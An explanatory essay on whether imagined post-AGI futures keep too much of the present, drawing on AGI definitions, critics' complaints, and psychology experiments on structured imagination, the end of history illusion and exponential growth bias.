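# Bias toward the familiar in imagined worlds after AGI

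## What counts as a bias toward the familiar, and how it could be shown

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work humans can do. Many people have described the world after AGI in novels, films, forecasts, economic models and essays by the heads of AI companies. Their descriptions tend to keep much of the present: people go to work and draw salaries, the same few states compete with one another, ordinary humans stay in charge, and life changes about as fast as it does today. Some critics regard this as a systematic error caused by a bias toward the familiar, meaning a tendency to keep more of the present in an imagined future than that future's premises or the evidence support.

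A few bad guesses are not enough to show a bias toward the familiar. Anyone claiming one has to say how much of the present we should expect to survive AGI, and then show that people's errors lean toward keeping too much. If just as many accounts kept too little, the errors would not amount to a bias.

### AGI and the world after it

People use the term AGI for several different thresholds, and the choice affects how much of the present one should expect to last. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, quotes OpenAI's 2018 charter, which defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead requires the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and deliberately leaves out physical skills, specialised know-how and economic effects. An AI could meet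 that standard and still be no use as a patent lawyer. A working human patent lawyer would therefore be much more surprising in a world with AGI as OpenAI defines it than in a world with AGI that only meets the 2025 definition.

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, took one claim, that current systems are AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks, and ran it through five families of definitions using evidence from 2024 and 2025. Only the family that measures task performance certified the claim. Three did not, and the economic family could not settle it without data on how much labour AI had replaced. (Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, so other judges might sort the cases differently.)

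The dispute became practical in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, both said that AGI was here. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither gave a definition or a test. Astra scored 97.6% on a very hard mathematics benchmark but 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test closer to ordinary office work, so it was still some way from doing essentially all intellectual work.

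Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every domain. George Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) that many people now say "AGI" when they mean superintelligence. This matters because a scene that is believable in a world with human-level AI may be absurd in a world with superintelligence. A critic who has superintelligence in mind can therefore fault an author for a scene that was only meant to depict a world with AGI.

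A post-AGI world is a society in which AGI exists and is widely used. A depiction is any account of a future world, whether a story, a scenario, an essay or an economic model. The definition is deliberately broad because the same habits of mind could affect any of the methods people use to imagine the future. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* surveys these methods, which include novels and films, expert studies and exercises involving the public.

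### What the critics say goes wrong

The complaints overlap, but six recur:

- The future is the present plus gadgets. An essay from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute charges AI elites with a severe lack of imagination, and describes the future they picture as "the present, only worse".
- Humans remain the protagonists, however far ahead the story goes. *Isn’t this AI stuff just science fiction?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, objects that nobody should expect the world a million years from now to be full of "hairless apes".
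- Institutions carry on unchanged. Jan Kulveit's *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* (2026) complains that economists assume secure property rights, recognisable firms and a clean line between capital and labour, when AGI might upset any of these.
- Timescales stay put, so that research, politics and business move at the pace of human brains even after machines do most of the thinking.
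- The customs of one place pass for the customs of the world. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) argues that influential essays on AGI carry the assumptions of the American technology industry, and that futures with other institutions in the lead "simply do not appear".
- Readers mistake detail for likelihood. Sceptics in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) contend that a string of individually plausible steps can make an implausible whole.

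The complaint about detail differs from the others because a detailed story can describe a strange future as easily as a familiar one. Sceptics who make this complaint usually target *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI improves itself very quickly. Its defenders reply that spelling out the steps forces critics to say which one they doubt. Nobody accuses the scenario of keeping too much of the present. Detail still belongs on the list because the easiest details to supply come from the life an author already knows, and they can make a familiar future seem more probable than it is.

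### Belief, convenience and wish

An author can put an office or a nation-state into a post-AGI world because she believes it will still exist, because she wants to give readers something familiar, or because she would like it to last. Only the first reason involves a prediction that could be wrong.

Someone may hold the belief without ever having examined it. In *Taking AGI Literally* (2026), the economist Tom Cunningham admitted that after two years of working on the economics of AI, he had never really asked himself what the world would be like if computers could do everything humans can. He had read the arguments that things would "go bananas" but had not absorbed them. Kulveit similarly complains that economists assume answers to questions they have not asked.

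It is harder to tell from outside when a writer keeps to the familiar for convenience. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, gave avoiding "sci-fi" baggage as one reason for the way he wrote "Machines of Loving Grace", his 2024 essay on the good that AI could do, according to a copy on the Longterm Wiki. A critic who infers from the sober tone of such an essay how much change its author expects could be badly wrong.

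Convenience and wish can both shape one document. In 2022 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technology, offered prizes for imagined worlds with AGI. Under the rules on its *Worldbuilding competition* page, the year was 2045, AGI had existed for at least five years, the US, the EU and China kept an uneasy balance of power, and there had been no major wars. In the institute's podcast *Anthony Aguirre and Anna Yelizarova on FLI’s Worldbuilding Contest* (2022), Yelizarova, one of the organisers, said that 2045 was "very easy to imagine", because most people now living would still be around, and that they were trying to keep much of what exists today. Those are reasons of convenience. Aguirre, also an organiser, expressed a wish when he said the worlds had to be ones people would want to live in. Neither was making a forecast, and according to the contest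 page, worldbuilding "is not prediction".

Still, 352 people from 44 countries entered, and each spent time in a 2045 with three familiar great powers. People can come to expect things that an author included only for convenience. They also add familiar things themselves. Under what literary theorists call the principle of minimal departure, readers assume that a fictional world is as close to the real one as the text allows. Mikkonen (2011), in *There is no such thing as pure fiction*, credits the principle to David Lewis and Marie-Laure Ryan. The handbook entry *Possible Worlds* gives the example of a winged horse, which readers picture as an ordinary horse except for the wings. Similarly, if an author writes nothing about money after AGI, her readers will probably assume it still exists.

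### Continuity is often right

None of this makes a familiar element wrong. Most of next year will look like this year, and forecasters who bet that way usually win. The If Anyone Builds It page, whose whole purpose is to argue that AI will upend the world, grants that the rule of thumb "nothing ever happens" performs very well most of the time. Kulveit grants it too. Technologists expected society to change radically once everyone had free access to most human knowledge, or could reach almost anyone instantly, and economists who adjusted a few parameters and left the structure of their models alone mostly did fine. (A commenter under the essay asked whether the world with the internet is really so like the world without it. It is a fair question: growth rates can hold steady while people's days change a great deal.)

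Some people expect AGI to go the same way. 吴 (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (roughly, "When has AGI really arrived?"), reports that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy thinks AGI will blend into existing growth so smoothly that nobody will be able to find the turning point, even in hindsight. Some familiar things might also become more important. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that if AI replaces labour, factories and data centres will matter more relative to human effort and existing powers will become more entrenched, contrary to the common remark that money will stop mattering. Leaving capital out of an imagined future because it sounds old-fashioned would be the opposite mistake from favouring the familiar.

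The assumption that "nothing ever happens" is rarely wrong, but the exceptions are the cases people most want to know about. Life expectancy and income per person stayed nearly flat from 1000 BC until about 1800 and then shot up. A forecaster in 1750 who bet on continuity could have had an excellent record and still missed the Industrial Revolution. A long run of successful bets on continuity is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, though this does not settle whether AGI is another such break.

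### Three ways to test the charge

The obvious test for this bias is to compare imagined post-AGI worlds with a real one. Until one exists, researchers can use laboratory tasks, compare older depictions of years that have now arrived with what happened, or check whether each depiction is consistent with its own premises.

In the laboratory, a researcher can give people a task that doesn't require them to stick to what they know, or a task with a correct answer, and measure which way they err. Work on structured imagination, for example, has found that newly invented things inherit the typical features of known things in the same category. Such experiments can isolate a habit of mind, but they cannot show that the habit produced any particular economist's model, since an economist has months, colleagues and data that the volunteers lack.

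Researchers can test for this bias by comparing old depictions of the future with what happened. In *The World Set Free* (1914), H. G. Wells imagined an atomic bomb. He had the energy source right, but his bomb kept burning for days, whereas real ones explode all at once. This could be a bias toward the familiar, since he made a new weapon behave like ordinary fire, but such explanations are easy to construct afterwards. Other writers erred in the opposite direction by depicting too much machine intelligence too soon. As Musser notes, HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, started work in January 1992, and Skynet, the machine mind of the *Terminator* films, became self-aware in August 1997. A fair test therefore needs a sample that wasn't chosen for its successes or errors. It also needs writers who meant to predict, but Centauri Dreams, a site about space exploration, argues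 that most science fiction writers were asking what would happen if some new idea came true. The test would also cover only worlds without AGI, so its lessons may not apply to worlds after AGI.

The premise check can be applied now, to a single depiction. It asks whether everything else in the picture is consistent with what the author stipulates, for instance that AGI is cheap and widely used. Aguirre did this to his own contest. He acknowledged "a little bit of tension" between the power of AGI and a world not so different from the present one, and he left it to the entrants to explain how people had kept control of AGI and why it had not changed everything. An author can nearly always repair a contradiction by adding a premise, such as a law, and a consistent future may still never happen. Some writers hold that nobody can describe such a world at all, in which case consistency matters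 even less. But the check does produce a list of the extra premises, and one can then ask how likely each of them is.

### A lawyer in 2045

The sentence "In 2045 a lawyer rides a robot taxi to her office" could describe a world where AGI is at least five years old and in wide use. Only the robot taxi sounds futuristic, and people already ride in robot taxis in 2026. The lawyer's job, her office and her commute need more explaining than the taxi does.

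Legal work is intellectual work, so AGI can do it by definition, and the lawyer keeps her job only if something other than ability decides who gets it. The law might reserve the role for humans, or clients might insist on a human. A commenter under Kulveit's essay expected a few careers to survive because of taboos against AIs having great authority over people, which applies more to a judge than to someone who drafts leases. In a chapter for the National Bureau of Economic Research, the economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) divides work into bottleneck tasks, which growth requires, and supplementary tasks, which it can do without. In his model, the economy eventually automates every bottleneck task but may leave some supplementary work entirely to humans, so on this account the lawyer would keep her job only if she did that kind of work.

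Her office requires a firm, or something like one. In Ronald Coase's classic explanation of firms, people organise inside a company when doing so costs less than buying each service on the market. Kulveit argues that AI could slash both costs, so that nobody can say how large firms would be, or whether the idea of a firm would still make sense. The office also requires enough human colleagues or visitors to justify a building. Her commute makes sense only if being there in person is worth the journey, in a profession where a video call will often do. If she is valued for being a human in the room, that could explain both her job and her taxi ride.

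The sentence never uses the word "wage", but readers assume she earns one, just as they fill in the ordinary parts of the winged horse. In Restrepo's model, wages approach the cost of the computing needed to reproduce the worker's output, and labour's share of national income falls toward zero. If computing stayed expensive, she might still earn a decent living, even as her income shrank relative to the rest of the economy.

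Some economists are more hopeful because of comparative advantage. Even someone who is better at everything gains by trading with others, because time spent on one task can't be spent on another. Kulveit answers that an AI can take on a second task by starting a copy of itself, which loses it only the cost of running the copy. If AGI replaced human work in general as efficiently as current AI replaces dull copywriting, comparative advantage could still hold with the price of human labour ten thousand times below the minimum wage. A depiction fails the premise check if it combines cheap, copyable AGI with comfortable salaries and offers comparative advantage as the only reason.

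Her human body is the safest detail to assume, mostly because the story is set in 2045. A lawyer who is 45 that year was born in 2000. She could be an unenhanced human, one without major genetic, neural or digital alteration, only if humanity survived the arrival of AGI and she declined or never encountered the enhancements available. Giving her the same body in a story set ten thousand years later would need much more justification.

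Kulveit calculates that if an analysis takes the likelier view on ten separate questions, and each view has a 60% chance of being right, the whole analysis holds in about 0.6% of possible worlds. With five such questions, the sentence about the lawyer would have about an 8% chance of being right. But this calculation treats the questions as independent, and the ones about the lawyer are linked. A law that kept legal work for humans would protect her job and her wage, and probably her office as well. Mentioning such a law would explain most of the scene. If the author leaves it out, readers can't tell from the sentence whether the author expects lawyers to last or only wants a character they will recognise at once.

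## Experiments on how people imagine things they have never seen

Nobody has seen a post-AGI world, so people who describe one have to build it from things they know. Psychologists have studied this by asking volunteers to invent animals, tools and fruit, and to picture events in their own futures. The experiments on invention give the clearest evidence of a bias toward the familiar. The experiments on people's own futures are more disputed. Very few experiments concern the future of a whole society.

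### Animals from another planet

In 1994 the psychologist Thomas Ward asked people to imagine, draw and describe animals that might live on a distant planet. The drawings looked much like Earth animals, with eyes, legs and matching left and right halves. The resemblance remained even when people were told to use their wildest imagination. Ward found the same tendency, which he called structured imagination, in the extraterrestrials of science fiction writers. In 1997 he and a colleague told volunteers to make the creatures wildly different from Earth animals, and got similar results.

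Birdsell (2019), in *Creative Cognition*, gave a version of the task to students in Japan. Of the 25 creatures they completed, 88% had eyes and 72% had legs. One in five had a less predictable body, such as a balloon, a dust particle or a chocolate bar, though the chocolate bar had eyes, arms and legs. But Birdsell asked the students to describe the creature's sensory organs and appendages, which is close to asking for eyes and legs.

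That objection applies beyond one classroom. *The Role of Imagination in Exemplar Generation* argues that studies of structured imagination use materials that themselves bring familiar examples to mind, and its own experiment used abstract shapes to weaken the effect. Even the word "animal" may prompt familiar examples. But people who write about the world after AGI work from similar prompts. An economist describing "the labour market in 2045" has already chosen a category full of familiar members. So although the prompts make the laboratory result harder to interpret, they also make the task more like what authors do.

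A second problem is that the animal drawings are evidence about where people's ideas come from, but they can't show that the ideas are wrong. Nobody knows what lives on other planets, and eyes evolved many times independently on Earth, so an alien with eyes may be a good guess.

### The first example that comes to mind

Ward explained his results with his path-of-least-resistance model. In this model, people inventing a new animal first recall a known one, usually something as specific as a dog. They then give the new animal the dog's properties and change a few to suit the new planet. They could instead start from something more abstract, such as what any living thing needs to feed itself, but that is harder. If the model is right, people will borrow most from the examples that come to mind most easily.

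Psychologists at Texas A&M University tested this prediction by giving two tasks to separate groups of students. Thirty students wrote down the first 20 animals they could think of. Another 71 imagined a planet very different from Earth, drew an animal that lived there, and then wrote about what had influenced them. The experimenters took the drawings away before the writing so that students wouldn't report a likeness they had only just noticed as an influence. Forty-five of the 71 named specific Earth animals. Of the 32 different animals they named, 29 also appeared on the first group's lists. Animals listed by more students in the first group tended to be named as influences by more students in the second group, with a correlation of 0.49, or 0.67 leaving out humans.

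Students who named no Earth animal as an influence drew creatures that raters judged more original (4.3 on a seven-point scale, against 3.2 for the rest). Yet 99% of all drawings had at least one ordinary sense organ and 91% were symmetrical, and the two groups did not differ significantly on either measure. If this holds for authors too, asking them where they got their ideas will miss a good deal of what they borrowed.

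Only one of the 30 students listed "human" as an animal, but 12 of the 71 people who invented a creature based it on humans, more than on any other species. In a related experiment, students gave a creature a more human shape if they had been told that it was intelligent, was emotionally complex or had opposable thumbs. Every depiction of AGI has to include intelligence, so authors may picture an AI as a sort of person without deciding to.

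The experimenters then asked 135 students to invent a tool for an intelligent alien species, and told 69 of them that the aliens had no arms, legs or similar appendages. Students in this group still drew on human tools, with 72% naming specific Earth tools as influences, compared with 64% of the others. Students named hammers most often. They adapted these tools to the aliens' bodies. Only 23% of the tools for limbless aliens had handles, compared with 73% of the rest, and 39% had a mouthpiece, compared with 1%.

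This experiment is similar to checking whether a depiction fits its own premises. Most students recognized that a creature without hands has little use for a handle, though nearly a quarter drew one anyway. The premise changed the part of the tool it most obviously affected, but students were just as ready to start from a hammer. An author might treat AGI the same way, replacing a law firm's paralegals with software but still assuming the firm would exist.

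The experimenters varied how strongly they encouraged students to be original when imagining fruit. Of the students who got no special instructions, 66% named a real fruit or other familiar plant product as an influence. The share was 62% among students urged to be as creative as they could, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and 48% among those told not to feel bound by Earth fruit. So some instructions reduce reliance on the familiar, but students in all three groups still borrowed most from the fruits that come to mind most readily.

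How easily an animal or tool came to mind also predicted borrowing better than how typical, familiar or common people considered it. What comes to mind easily varies from person to person, so a bias toward the familiar in depictions of the future would be a bias toward what is familiar to the author. Two authors with different lives could then keep different parts of the present in the futures they imagine.

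The participants were American students, most with no particular stake in the result, and they may have been wrong about what influenced them. About a third named no influence, so borrowing from a specific example is common but not necessary. Still, expertise does not seem to remove the habit. Design engineers who had seen an example, such as a spill-proof cup, included features of it in their own designs even when experimenters told them not to.

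### Futures made out of memories

Inventing an animal mostly takes knowledge of animals, but picturing an event in one's own life also draws on episodic memory, the memory of particular experiences. *Episodic Future Thinking* (Schacter, Benoit and Szpunar, 2017) reviews the constructive episodic simulation hypothesis, which proposes that people imagine an event that has not happened by retrieving pieces of several past experiences and recombining them. Someone imagining next month's dinner might put a friend's face from one evening into a restaurant from another. The same flexibility makes memory fallible, because people sometimes mistake a combination of pieces from separate events for a real memory.

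Several kinds of evidence support the hypothesis. Older adults give fewer specific details than young adults both when they remember the past and when they imagine the future. Remembering and imagining also activate a common network of brain regions. But older adults also gave fewer specific details when they merely described a picture, so some of the similarity may come from how people talk. A training experiment is less open to this objection. Volunteers watched a video of people doing routine things in a kitchen and practised recalling the details. Afterwards they gave more specific details when they remembered and when they imagined, but not when they described pictures.

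The hypothesis is that people imagine new things using memories. They can combine those memories in very strange ways, so they aren't limited to imagining the past over again.

General knowledge probably matters more than memories of particular events when people imagine societies. Schacter and colleagues report that people with semantic dementia, who lose much of their general knowledge but remember past events relatively well, have marked difficulty imagining future events. K.C., an amnesic patient, had lost his memories of past events but kept his general knowledge. Yamashiro, Liu and Zhang (2022) recount in *Implicit intertemporal trajectories in cognitive representations of the self and nation* that he could not imagine events in his own future but could imagine events in his community's. Imagining wages or governments after AGI relies mainly on general knowledge, but most experiments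 on imagining the future have tested memory for particular events.

### Standard futures and blurred ones

People also imagine future events as more standard than past ones. Kane, Van Boven and McGraw (2012), in *Prototypical prospection*, ran four experiments comparing the two, all with situations their volunteers knew well:

- 56 students imagined that they had met three homeless people in the past year, or would meet three in the next. Those looking ahead rated the three as more alike (4.4 against 3.6 on a seven-point scale) and as closer to the average homeless person.
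- 73 people described three past or three future pizza orders. The future orders were more alike, but the difference in how typical they were could have been chance.
- 76 students chose between a concrete and an abstract description of 25 actions. Making a list, for example, could be "writing things down" or "getting organized". They chose the abstract description 73% of the time for future actions and 62% for past ones.
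- 38 students drew a tropical holiday set a year ago or a year from now. In 59% of pairs, judges who didn't know about the difference picked the future drawing as the more prototypical.

The drawings are the most persuasive, since nobody had to assess their own imagination, although 59% is not far above the 50% that guessing would give. (The published test statistic for this result looks too large, apparently because it compares 59% with zero instead of with 50%. The corrected figure is still significant.)

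In a pilot study, Kane and colleagues also asked 49 students to think about a party they had been to or would go to. Those who thought about a future party said they relied on imagination much more than those who thought about a past one, and on memory about as much. People evidently feel freer when they think about the future, but they still imagine something ordinary.

The prototype of a pizza order is an ordinary pizza order, but the prototype of "the future" might be flying cars and glass towers, and the prototype of advanced AI might be a robot from a film. So people who imagine a prototype don't necessarily imagine the present. If Kane and colleagues' result extends to post-AGI worlds, depictions of those worlds should resemble one another, but only some of the resemblances would come from keeping too much of today.

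Construal-level theory also holds that people picture near events concretely and distant events abstractly, so that moving house tomorrow brings to mind boxes and tape, while moving next year brings to mind a fresh start. Kane and colleagues tested this in their third experiment by having some students imagine actions a week away and others a year away. Overall, distance made no significant difference. Students thinking about the future chose the abstract descriptions 76% of the time at a year and 69% at a week, a difference in the predicted direction but well within chance. The effect was about a third the size of the one in the 1998 experiment they were repeating. With so few students, they could easily have missed a real effect, and they did not treat the null result as evidence against the theory.

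Even if construal-level theory is right, it doesn't clearly predict a bias toward the familiar. An abstract picture of 2060 contains few offices and payslips because it contains few details of any kind. Familiar details may appear later, when the author writes a scene or a reader fills in what the author left out.

Many people cannot picture the future as far ahead as 2060. In *Cognitive representations of the future*, Tonn, Hemrick and Conrad (2006) surveyed 572 people from 24 countries online. The word "future" made respondents think of a point 15 years ahead on average, with a median of 10, and their ability to imagine the future went "dark" at around 15 to 20 years. Respondents themselves reported what they could imagine, and the researchers did not set them a task to check it.

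The Future of Life Institute's 2022 contest asked for worlds set in 2045, 23 years ahead and further than a typical survey respondent could imagine. Yet one of its organisers called 2045 very easy to imagine. She may have been right if people can easily imagine a distant year by filling it with people and institutions that exist now. The survey also doesn't establish whether distant years are harder to imagine because of the time itself or because of the changes people expect by then. If the changes are the cause, a world five years after AGI could be harder to imagine than a world 30 years from now without it.

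### Do people expect to stop changing?

The evidence so far concerns what people picture, not what they believe will happen. People who find a change hard to imagine may conclude that it is unlikely. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) proposed this in *The End of History Illusion* as one explanation for a finding about how people see themselves, but said their data could not establish the cause.

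Quoidbach and colleagues studied more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68, most of whom they recruited through the website of a French television show about happiness. In the first study, 7,519 adults filled in a personality questionnaire as they were now, and then again either as they had been ten years earlier or as they expected to be in ten years. The researchers compared people's predictions with the memories of people ten years older, for example 18-year-olds' predictions with 28-year-olds' memories. Across the age range, people expected their personalities to change less than people ten years older remembered theirs changing. The same was true of their values and of preferences such as their favourite music, their hobbies and their best friend.

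Quoidbach and colleagues measured the size of the effect by how closely two sets of answers agreed, with higher numbers meaning less change. Current and predicted personality agreed at 0.65, and current and remembered personality at 0.51. A separate American study tested the same people twice, about ten years apart, and found agreement of 0.52. By these figures, people remember about the right amount of change but predict too little. In a smaller study, people offered an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years' time, but only $80 to see a concert in the coming week by the band that was their favourite ten years ago.

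Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, doubted the evidence for the illusion. Jarrett argued that the comparison of bands was flawed, because people looking back might have heard ten years of disappointing albums, and that the American study used a different questionnaire. People may also know that they will change without knowing in which direction. If someone is equally likely to become shyer or more outgoing, their best prediction is no change.

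Quoidbach and colleagues had tried to deal with this last problem by asking 1,163 people simply how much they had changed, or would change, as a person. The gap between past and future remained. But the problem is an important one for anybody judging depictions of life after AGI. An economist could be sure that wages will change enormously, have no idea whether they will rise or fall, and so leave them where they are. Her depiction would look biased toward the familiar when her beliefs were nothing of the kind. (It would still mislead readers about how much change she expects in total.)

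Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky later collected the data that Jarrett wanted. For *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change* (2017), they tracked 155 American college students for a year and 203 graduating students for four months. The students predicted slightly less change than they later remembered (by 0.18 standard deviations) and much less than their answers actually showed (by 0.72 standard deviations).

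Some of that larger gap is probably noise. People who take a questionnaire twice give slightly different answers even if they haven't changed, which adds to measured change but not to a prediction made in one sitting. The only exception to the general pattern was a ten-item personality test, the more reliable of the two that Molouki and colleagues used. This fits the noise explanation, but a single exception is weak evidence.

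Molouki and colleagues also found that people mostly failed to foresee changes for the worse. Students whose personality scores fell by an average of 12 points on a 100-point scale had predicted a rise of nearly 4, while those whose scores rose by 13 had predicted a rise of about 8. An inability to imagine change should affect both groups about equally, so optimism seems to explain much of the failure to foresee declines.

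Another attempt used life satisfaction and ended in a dispute. Harris and Busseri (2019), in *Is there an ‘end of history illusion’ for life satisfaction?*, analysed 2,390 American adults who had rated their lives three times, about nine years apart. Of these, 38% predicted the amount of change accurately, 26% expected too much and 36% too little. Harris and Busseri emphasised that most people were accurate or expected too much, but it is equally true that more people expected too little than too much.

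Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020), in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, reanalysed the same survey and objected that averages hide individual changes, because some people's rises cancel out other people's falls. They measured the size of each person's change, whether up or down, and found that people underestimated it by about 0.15 points on a scale from 0 to 10. This gap is small, and noise could account for part of it. Busseri and Harris (2020) restated their original finding in a reply.

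The "end of history illusion" may also depend on culture. The Psychologist reports that Brian Haas and Kazufumi Omura compared around 5,000 middle-aged people in Japan and the United States and found differences in how susceptible they were to it. On balance, people probably do underestimate how much they will change, but by less than the illusion's name suggests.

Findings about how people imagine their own personalities may not apply to how they imagine the world around them. *Personality traits are less stable than people think* (Wright, Krämer and colleagues, 2026) found that a representative sample of 887 Americans rated personality as changing less over a lifetime than most other parts of life. People who expect their personality to stay the same may therefore readily expect changes in work or money. According to SciTechDaily, Leaf Van Boven, one of the psychologists who ran the experiments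 with pizza orders and holiday drawings, said that people hold the belief only about themselves. If he is right, the illusion is little reason to think people underestimate changes in society.

### Imagining a country's future

There are few experiments on how people imagine the future of a society, and most of them measure whether people are hopeful. In one set that Yamashiro and colleagues review, Americans and Canadians listed future events that they were excited or worried about. They listed more exciting events than worrying ones for their own futures, but the reverse for their country's.

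Yamashiro and colleagues extended this to the past. In March and April 2020 they gave 912 Americans and Britons a minute at a time to list good or bad events in their own past, their own future, their country's past and their country's future. Responses about the national future were even more negative than those about the national past. The pandemic lockdowns were just starting, when gloom was understandable, but people remained negative about their countries in a second round after the restrictions had ended.

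These volunteers imagined decline, which is a kind of change, so they did not think of their countries as having reached a final state. But a bad event such as a recession can still be familiar, and the experimenters counted good and bad events without scoring how closely they resembled the present. A list of wars, recessions and corrupt elections would fit the Montreal AI Ethics Institute essay's complaint about futures that are "the present, only worse".

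None of these experiments put AGI into the imagined world, but the task of designing tools for limbless aliens could be adapted. Researchers would ask one group to describe an ordinary working day in 2045 and another to describe the same day given that AGI is cheap and widely used, then record which familiar things the second group changed. If they also asked how likely each remaining item was, they could distinguish people who expect offices to survive from people who only used an office as a setting. Giving some economists and novelists the same task with a month to revise would also be useful, since the students who invented a fruit in one session had little time to reconsider their first ideas.

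## Experiments on exponential growth, and the speed of change in AI scenarios

A writer who sets a story five years after AGI has to decide how much could have changed by then. If her guess is too low, she will keep more of the present than she should. She may guess too low because of exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate quantities that grow by a constant percentage. But she might also expect slow change because she thinks people will still have to approve, build and learn things at human speed, which is not a misjudgment of growth.

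### Guessing where a curve goes

In 1975 the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people an index of air pollution for the years 1970 to 1974: 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148. Some had to predict the 1979 figure by intuition, and others had to say when the index would reach 25,000 if nobody intervened. The correct answers were 25,000 and 1979. *Exponential Growth Bias and the Law* (Teichman and Zamir, 2022) reports that in some versions of the experiment, 90% of participants gave less than half the correct figure, and two-thirds gave less than a tenth of it. They did no better with a graph, or when they estimated each year in turn.

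Hanjo Hamann later pointed out that the five pollution figures don't follow an exponential function exactly, and that pollution need not grow exponentially. The first flaw hardly matters here, because the figures are rounded powers of the number e and continuing them gives about 22,000 for 1979, while most people's guesses were off by a factor of ten. The second is more serious, because a low guess might reflect a sensible belief that pollution levels off.

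In a follow-up experiment, reported in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, Wagenaar and Timmers met that objection by asking 128 Dutch psychology students to assume that growth would continue unchecked. Some students saw three points on a curve, and others saw five or seven points covering the same rise. The students still guessed far too low, and those who saw more points guessed even lower. Based on the equations that Wagenaar and Timmers fitted to the answers, a student who saw the numbers climb from 3 to 148 would typically have predicted about 780 after seeing three points and about 320 after seeing seven. The correct answer was about 8,100. The researchers thought that people judge growth from the gaps between neighbouring points, which shrink as the points get closer together. Someone who follows every new AI model might therefore expect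 less growth than someone who checks every few years, though that is only a guess.

In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene, 2022), 521 people extended trends in scatterplots. They extended straight lines accurately and with little bias, but underestimated exponential curves when the data were noisy.

People also tend to remember recent exponential growth as nearly linear. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports a March 2020 study that asked people how many coronavirus cases there had been on each of the past five days. On average, their estimates rose almost in a straight line. They were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and they understated growth over the period by 45.7%. An author who judges the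 speed of AI progress by looking back on the past few years could make the same mistake before predicting anything.

### The size of the bias

*Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (Stango and Zinman, 2009) found that American households with stronger exponential growth bias borrowed more and saved less than otherwise similar households.

Their measure came from a 1983 national survey, described in *Fuzzy Math and Red Ink*, an earlier working paper by Stango and Zinman. The survey asked people to imagine buying $1,000 of furniture in 12 monthly instalments. People first guessed the total they would pay, then the interest rate this implied. The most common total was $1,200, which looks like 20% interest. The true rate is about 35%, because the buyer pays off the debt during the year and so owes much less than $1,000 for most of it. Fewer than 1% of people gave a rate that matched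 their own total, and nearly all the rest gave one that was too low. Some of them may not have attempted the sum, since the most common answer was 18%, close to what credit cards charged at the time.

Levy and Tasoff, in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, designed a more direct test. They asked 569 Americans ten questions such as how much $100 would be worth after growing by 10% a period for 20 periods. The participants had a week to answer online, could use a calculator or ask a friend, and earned up to 80 cents a question for accuracy. Levy and Tasoff then summarised each person's bias with a single number, α, using this formula:

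perceived size = (1 + αg)^T + (1 − α)gT

The quantity starts at 1 and grows by a fraction g in each of T periods. If α is 1, the second term is zero and the person sees the growth correctly. If α is 0, the formula reduces to 1 + gT, a straight line. For the $100, the correct answer is about $673 and the straight-line answer is $300.

The median α was 0.53, which would turn the $673 into about $375. Only 4% of the participants were almost exactly right. Education made no difference. A third had an α of zero, meaning they ignored compounding altogether. Similarly, in an experiment that Teichman and Zamir describe, about a third of participants said they had multiplied the growth rate by the number of periods.

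### Doubling every four months

Suppose a measure of AI ability doubles every four months. It reaches 8 times its starting value after one year (three doublings) and 512 times after three years (nine doublings). Someone who extends the first year's gain in a straight line adds 7 times the starting value each year and expects 22 times after three years, which is too low by a factor of about 23.

In the formula, the straight-line answer comes from setting g to 7, T to 3 and α to 0. With the median α of 0.53, the same person would expect about 114 times. (Levy and Tasoff fitted the formula to questions about savings, so it is only a rough guide to growth this fast.)

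The error also depends on the length of the periods people think in, because shorter periods leave more compounding for them to neglect. The growth in the previous example is equivalent to 100% every four months. If someone hears it stated this way and adds that amount nine times, she expects the measure to be only 10 times as large after three years. With the median α, she would expect it to be about 50 times as large.

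People may estimate exponential growth much better when they are told the doubling time instead of the daily growth rate. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, told Swiss university students that a country had 974 cases of a disease and asked how many it would have in 30 days. One group was told that cases grew by 26% a day, and the other that they doubled every three days. The correct answer for both was about a million, but the median guess was 15,000 in the first group and 256,000 in the second. METR describes AI progress with a doubling time, the number of months it takes for the length of software tasks that AI can complete to double, so its readers get the more helpful version. They may still guess too low, as two-thirds of the students given the doubling time did.

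The students showed the bias even though they knew about it. More than four in five thought that most other participants had guessed too low. Levy and Tasoff's participants showed the bias even though they were free to calculate, as people who publish AI forecasts usually do. Advanced students of economics and business also show it, though less than other students.

### A different mistake about speed

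An author can also get the speed of change wrong even if she judges exponential growth correctly. A drug might take ten years to develop, with three years of design and seven of trials and approval. If AI cuts the design work to a day, she might expect the drug to take seven years. Her arithmetic is right, but she has assumed that trials and approval will take as long after AGI as they do now.

Experiments with pollution figures can't settle whether that assumption is right, because it depends on what happens in hospitals, on building sites and in parliaments. Critics of slow forecasts sometimes merge the two mistakes by replying that people are bad at exponentials. That reply doesn't address someone who has drawn the curve correctly and expects regulators to cause delays.

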